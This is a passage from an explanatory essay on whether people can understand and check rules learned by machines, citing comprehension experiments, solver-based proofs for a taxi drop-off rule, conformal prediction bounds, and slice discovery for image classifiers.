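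Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, ran the first experiment to meet this standard. They gave 43 students facts about invented chemicals and asked them to learn which pairs were "exothermic". The rule had the same structure as "X is a grandparent of Y", but the new names hid this. Of the 22 students who had to find the rule from examples, one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a test with new cases. After they saw the rules that Metagol had learned, their average rose to 5.24.

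Practice explains at most part of this gain, because another 21 students, who saw the rules from the start, averaged 4.33. But five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would have scored about 2.5. Many students probably answered "don't know" the first time, which makes the improvement look larger. All the students had studied logic and the programming language Prolog, so taxi staff might find the same rules harder.

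### What makes a rule hard to read?

In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 students programs that defined four family relations. Each program called its relation p, so the students had to work out what it meant. Half of the programs used an extra predicate, p1, which meant "parent". The average scores below combine the published results for students who named the relation correctly, incorrectly or not at all:

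| Relation | Rules without p1 | Rules with p1 | Students who named it correctly | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 | 28 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 | 50 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 54 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4 | 32 | 4.2 |

Great-grandparent had the longest program but the highest score, perhaps because its eight rules all follow one pattern. Ancestor, the only recursive definition, was the hardest. The students saw the relations in the order of the table, so practice may have raised the later scores and tiredness may have lowered the last one.

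The low figure for "grandfather" may have another cause. As printed in the paper, the version with p1 accepts X if X is a parent of Y's father, which includes paternal grandmothers and leaves out maternal grandfathers. If the students saw this version, some of the names counted as incorrect may have been right.

Programs were easier to understand with familiar names such as "mother" than with codes such as q1. The invented predicate helped much less. It cut the great-grandparent program from eight rules to three, but scores rose only when the other names were codes and students answered the questions before naming the relation, and the evidence for this increase was weak (p = 0.09, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the predicate had no effect).

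Rules can also be harder to understand when they must be read in order. Muggleton and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which people described a class three times more accurately from independent rules than from a list they had to read from top to bottom. The bathroom rule from NeSyViT is part of an ordered list.

### When explanations help and when they harm

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) tested whether rules learned by a program could teach people the Island Game, which is noughts and crosses in a different form. A player wins by controlling all three territories on one island or three territories with the same resource. The researchers recruited 90 people online and compared the 58 whose initial scores were near the average. All of them practised on nine positions and saw the correct moves. Half also received explanations in words and pictures, based on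 the learned rules.

The explanations helped people find wins that took two moves (p = 0.028) and made no clear difference to wins in one move. On wins in three moves, people who received explanations did worse after training than before (p = 0.005). A common correction for three comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and only the harm on three-move wins meets it.

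The paper proposes that a useful explanation must be short enough to learn and must save effort compared with solving the problem directly. A rule for winning in one move saves no effort because the win is already easy to find. The strategy for three moves has seven clauses, and few people could describe more than two of them, although the limit was four in a group of students. By this estimate, people could learn the drop-off rule but not Rapid's 15-clause rule for the orange-crowned warbler. These limits are rough because they come from the written answers of 43 people. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) found that teaching simple concepts before the ones that build on them can make complex material easier to learn.

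A language model could also translate a rule into ordinary prose. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* with a learned strategy for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. The best test splits the possible faults most evenly. With eight possible faults, an even split gives 1 bit of information, while a one-to-seven split gives 0.54 bits.

The study compared 40 people who learned on their own, 62 who read explanations from language models and 42 who read short explanations by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on two related tasks. Yet language models acting as judges had rated the generated explanations above hand-written templates that had taught people successfully in earlier studies.

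The researchers then looked at the 56 people who had done well on their first question. On circuits, those who read the experts' explanations did better than both other groups. The experts had stated the main decision rule briefly, while the models wrote longer, more structured text. This comparison was exploratory, so a new study needs to confirm it. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may write better explanations. Still, the result is a good reason to test explanations on people instead of relying on a model's rating.

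### Asking people to check every case

In these experiments, people applied a rule to one case at a time. A safety check is harder, because someone has to decide whether the rule gives an acceptable result in every case. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 people and a simulated game of capture the flag. Each question showed a starting position and a specification, a set of logical conditions on how the blue team could move. An example of such a condition would be "always stay away from red players". Participants had to choose between three answers:

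- Every plan that meets the specification wins.
- No plan can meet it.
- Some plan meets it but loses.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Random guessing would score 33%, but always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. People did lean towards that answer, and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that some participants stopped looking once they had found one winning plan.

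Translating the symbols into English or drawing a decision tree did not significantly improve accuracy, though people preferred the English version. The length and nesting of the specifications had no significant effect on accuracy either, perhaps because even the shortest one had 17 symbols. The 13 people who knew formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) did somewhat better, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

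Siu and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which trained computer scientists reasoned less logically when a specification mentioned real-world things. So although familiar names can make a rule easier to read, they can also encourage people to rely on what they know about the words. A manager who reads `not blocked(X)` may think of every way a street can be obstructed, while the solver treats `blocked` as a symbol with no further meaning.

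The specifications in the study used a logic for statements about time and were longer than the drop-off rule, so the 45% figure does not apply to short learned rules. Siu and colleagues also searched for papers that called such specifications interpretable and found 25, none of which had tested the claim on people.

### Proving a property of the rule

A solver is well suited to the question that people answered badly. To check that the drop-off rule never accepts a blocked spot, we can ask an answer set solver to find one that it does accept:

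`{ on_sidewalk(s); near_door(s); blocked(s) }.`
`good(X) :- on_sidewalk(X), near_door(X), not blocked(X).`
`:- not good(s).`
`:- not blocked(s).`

The first line lets the solver make each of three facts about a spot s true or false, which gives eight combinations. The last two lines keep only combinations in which s is both good and blocked. No answer set remains, so the property holds. Checking one spot is enough because the rule applies to each spot separately. Checking rules about several objects would require a limit on the number of objects or a different kind of proof.

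Now suppose the learner has added a second rule for a passenger who likes shaded benches:

`good(X) :- shaded(X), has_bench(X).`

With the two new predicates in the first line, the solver finds a counterexample: a spot that is shaded, has a bench and is blocked. Someone can then add `not blocked(X)` to the second rule and run the check again. The solver cannot miss this case, even in a set of 20 rules where a person might overlook it.

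A rule that accepts nothing would also pass the test. Deleting the last line of the program lets the solver check that at least one spot can be good.

Some counterexamples cannot occur. If we ask whether the original rule ever accepts a spot in the road, the solver may return one that is both in the road and on the sidewalk. We can exclude such cases with another constraint:

`:- on_sidewalk(X), in_road(X).`

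The proof then succeeds, but it now assumes that the perception network never outputs both. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes networks with "shield layers", which give forbidden combinations a probability of zero. A shield could ensure that the network's output meets this assumption, but the network could still output only "sidewalk" for a spot in the road.

### From the symbols to the street

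The proof about blocked spots covers only the symbols. If the network misses 2% of blocked spots, the complete system may accept up to 2% of them, and fewer if some of the missed spots fail another condition. For example, the network would miss 200 of 10,000 blocked spots. If it classifies only 60 of those as both on the sidewalk and near a door, the system accepts 60, or 0.6% of the 10,000.

Even a small error rate per spot can make an error likely over many spots. Suppose the network misses 2% of blocked spots, and a taxi passes 50 blocked spots that meet the other two conditions. If the errors are independent, the probability that the system accepts at least one is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The miss rate also has to be measured by testing. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 2% would require the network to recognise 149 randomly chosen blocked spots without a miss.

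Conformal prediction turns such a test into a rule for handling doubtful symbols. Instead of one answer, the network gives a set of possible answers, such as "blocked", "clear" or both. For the drop-off rule, it could work like this:

1. Collect 499 photographs of blocked spots that the network did not see in training, and record its score for `blocked` on each.
2. Sort the scores and take the tenth lowest, say 0.08.
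3. Treat any new spot with a score of 0.08 or more as possibly blocked.
4. Accept a spot only if the rule accepts it under every possible answer.

A new blocked spot is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 500, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10/500 = 2%. Using the lowest score as the threshold would reduce this to 0.2%, but the taxi would then reject more clear spots. The guarantee is an average over spots like those in the photographs. It does not hold for snow if all the photographs show summer, and it may not hold separately for rare obstructions such as a fallen cable.

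The sets also become less useful as a rule needs more symbols. With ten symbols and a 2% error limit on each, all ten sets are guaranteed to contain the right answer only at least 80% of the time. Raising that to 98% would require a 0.2% limit per symbol, and therefore larger sets.

*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem for systems that steer by camera. Engineers can bound the perception error and then verify that the controller is safe for any error within the bound. A single bound for all situations has to cover the worst one, so the final guarantee may be too cautious to be useful. Waite and colleagues let the bound vary with the system's state, such as its position. This gave tighter guarantees for a simulated car that has to climb a hill, a much simpler problem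 than driving down a street.

Another approach verifies the network and the rule together, usually by checking whether small changes to an image, such as slight differences in brightness, can change the system's answer. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that carry probabilities through the rules, and shows that doing this verification exactly is NP^#P-hard. This is harder than an ordinary NP-hard problem, because even checking one candidate solution can involve a hard counting problem.

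Their method therefore calculates bounds that may be wider than necessary. To see how bounds can settle the question, suppose that for every small change to one photograph, the network's probabilities stay within these invented ranges:

| Predicate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| on_sidewalk | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| near_door | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| blocked | 0.70 | 0.90 |

If the system multiplies the probabilities, "good" can reach at most 0.95 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.23. A system that requires 0.5 will reject the spot no matter what the change is. If the upper bound were 0.6, the result would be inconclusive, because the true maximum could still be below 0.5.

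Manginas and colleagues found that their method scales exponentially better than solver-based verification, and they used it to verify a safety property on a real driving dataset. But such a proof covers only small changes to given images. If the network fails to detect an obstruction in the original photograph, the proof may show only that the network still fails to detect it when the light changes.

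### Using rules to find a network's weak spots

Rules can also help people improve a network that they cannot verify. *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, by Collevati, Eiter and Higuera, uses ILP to describe the images that a classifier gets wrong. A "slice" is a group of images with shared attributes, and the goal is to find slices on which the classifier often fails. The learner takes the images the classifier gets wrong as positive examples and those it gets right as negative ones, and searches for a rule that describes which images are hard.

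They first tested this on Super-CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with toy-like vehicles. They trained an object detector on 10,000 scenes in which utility bikes made up only 0.05% of the vehicles. The detector was supposed to call utility bikes "urban bicycles", but it often confused them with mountain bikes and called them "sports bicycles". As a result, it recognised only 80% of urban bicycles. Popper found this rule, along with a similar one for bikes facing north:

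`hard(V0) :- contains(V0,V1), south(V1), utility(V1).`

Under this rule, a scene is hard if it contains a utility bike facing south. Collevati and colleagues ran three learners with many settings and kept the conditions that appeared in at least a third of the resulting rules. They then generated 500 new scenes with utility bikes facing north or south and continued training, which raised the share of urban bicycles recognised to 94%. A second round of rules pointed to bikes facing north, and 500 more scenes raised that share to 98%. Over the two rounds, recognition of sports bicycles fell from 100% to 98%.

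The second test used ImageNet, a large collection of real photographs. Collevati and colleagues chose 11 types of vehicle, grouped them into five classes and made four types rare in training. The learned rules identified these four types, and the researchers added 1,866 photographs of them:

| Class | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure vehicle | 62.25% | 90.00% |
| Motorcycle | 83.50% | 96.00% |
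| Off-road vehicle | 85.00% | 90.50% |
| Passenger car | 80.75% | 90.25% |
| Van | 88.00% | 85.75% |
| All images | 80.32% | 90.55% |

Vans became slightly harder to recognise, probably because the classifier now favoured classes that look similar.

No learner was best in both tests. Popper was fast and returned few rules, but on ImageNet it found only one of the four rare types. FastLAS found all four but returned 408 rules, many of them irrelevant, and it ran out of time on some of the larger Super-CLEVR tasks. FOLD-R++, which is designed for rules with exceptions, found the problem in all nine weak classes of Super-CLEVR and found three of the four rare types on ImageNet.

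These tests were easier than a real audit. The researchers had planted the weak spots themselves, and each was a single type of vehicle, so counting errors by type would probably have revealed them too. The learners also received almost perfect descriptions of the images. The Super-CLEVR descriptions came from the program that generated the images, and people corrected GPT-4.1's descriptions of the ImageNet photographs. The researchers measured the improvement on the same images they had used to learn the rules and to decide how long to retrain, so a fresh set of images would give a fairer estimate.

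Still, a wrong rule does little harm here. If the new photographs do not help, a test will show it, and the researchers will have lost only some time.

### Why a close approximation cannot certify a network

A rule that approximates a network can suggest where the network fails but cannot prove that it is safe. Fossemò and colleagues define an explanation as a simple model that agrees closely with the network over some region of possible inputs. Fidelity measures the average agreement over sampled cases.

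Suppose a network chooses drop-off spots directly from photographs, and a learned rule agrees with it on 9,900 of 10,000 spots, a fidelity of 99%. A solver proves that the rule never accepts a blocked spot. If 200 of the 10,000 spots are blocked, the 100 disagreements could all be blocked spots that the network accepts. The network would then accept half of the blocked spots, even though the fidelity figure and the proof are both correct.

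Perfect agreement on the sample would be much better evidence. The network would have rejected all 200 blocked spots, so we could be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 1.5% of such spots. But this conclusion comes from testing the network on blocked spots, which we could have done without learning a rule. Collecting more photographs of blocked spots would tighten the limit faster than improving the rule's overall fidelity.

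An exact conversion, such as the one in *Logic of Hypotheses*, avoids the problem because a proof about the extracted formula also applies to the trained system's reasoning over the same rounded concepts. A company can get the same benefit by letting the approximate rule make the decisions instead of the network. The taxi may then choose worse spots where the network was right and the rule is wrong, but the solver's proof will apply to the rule in use.
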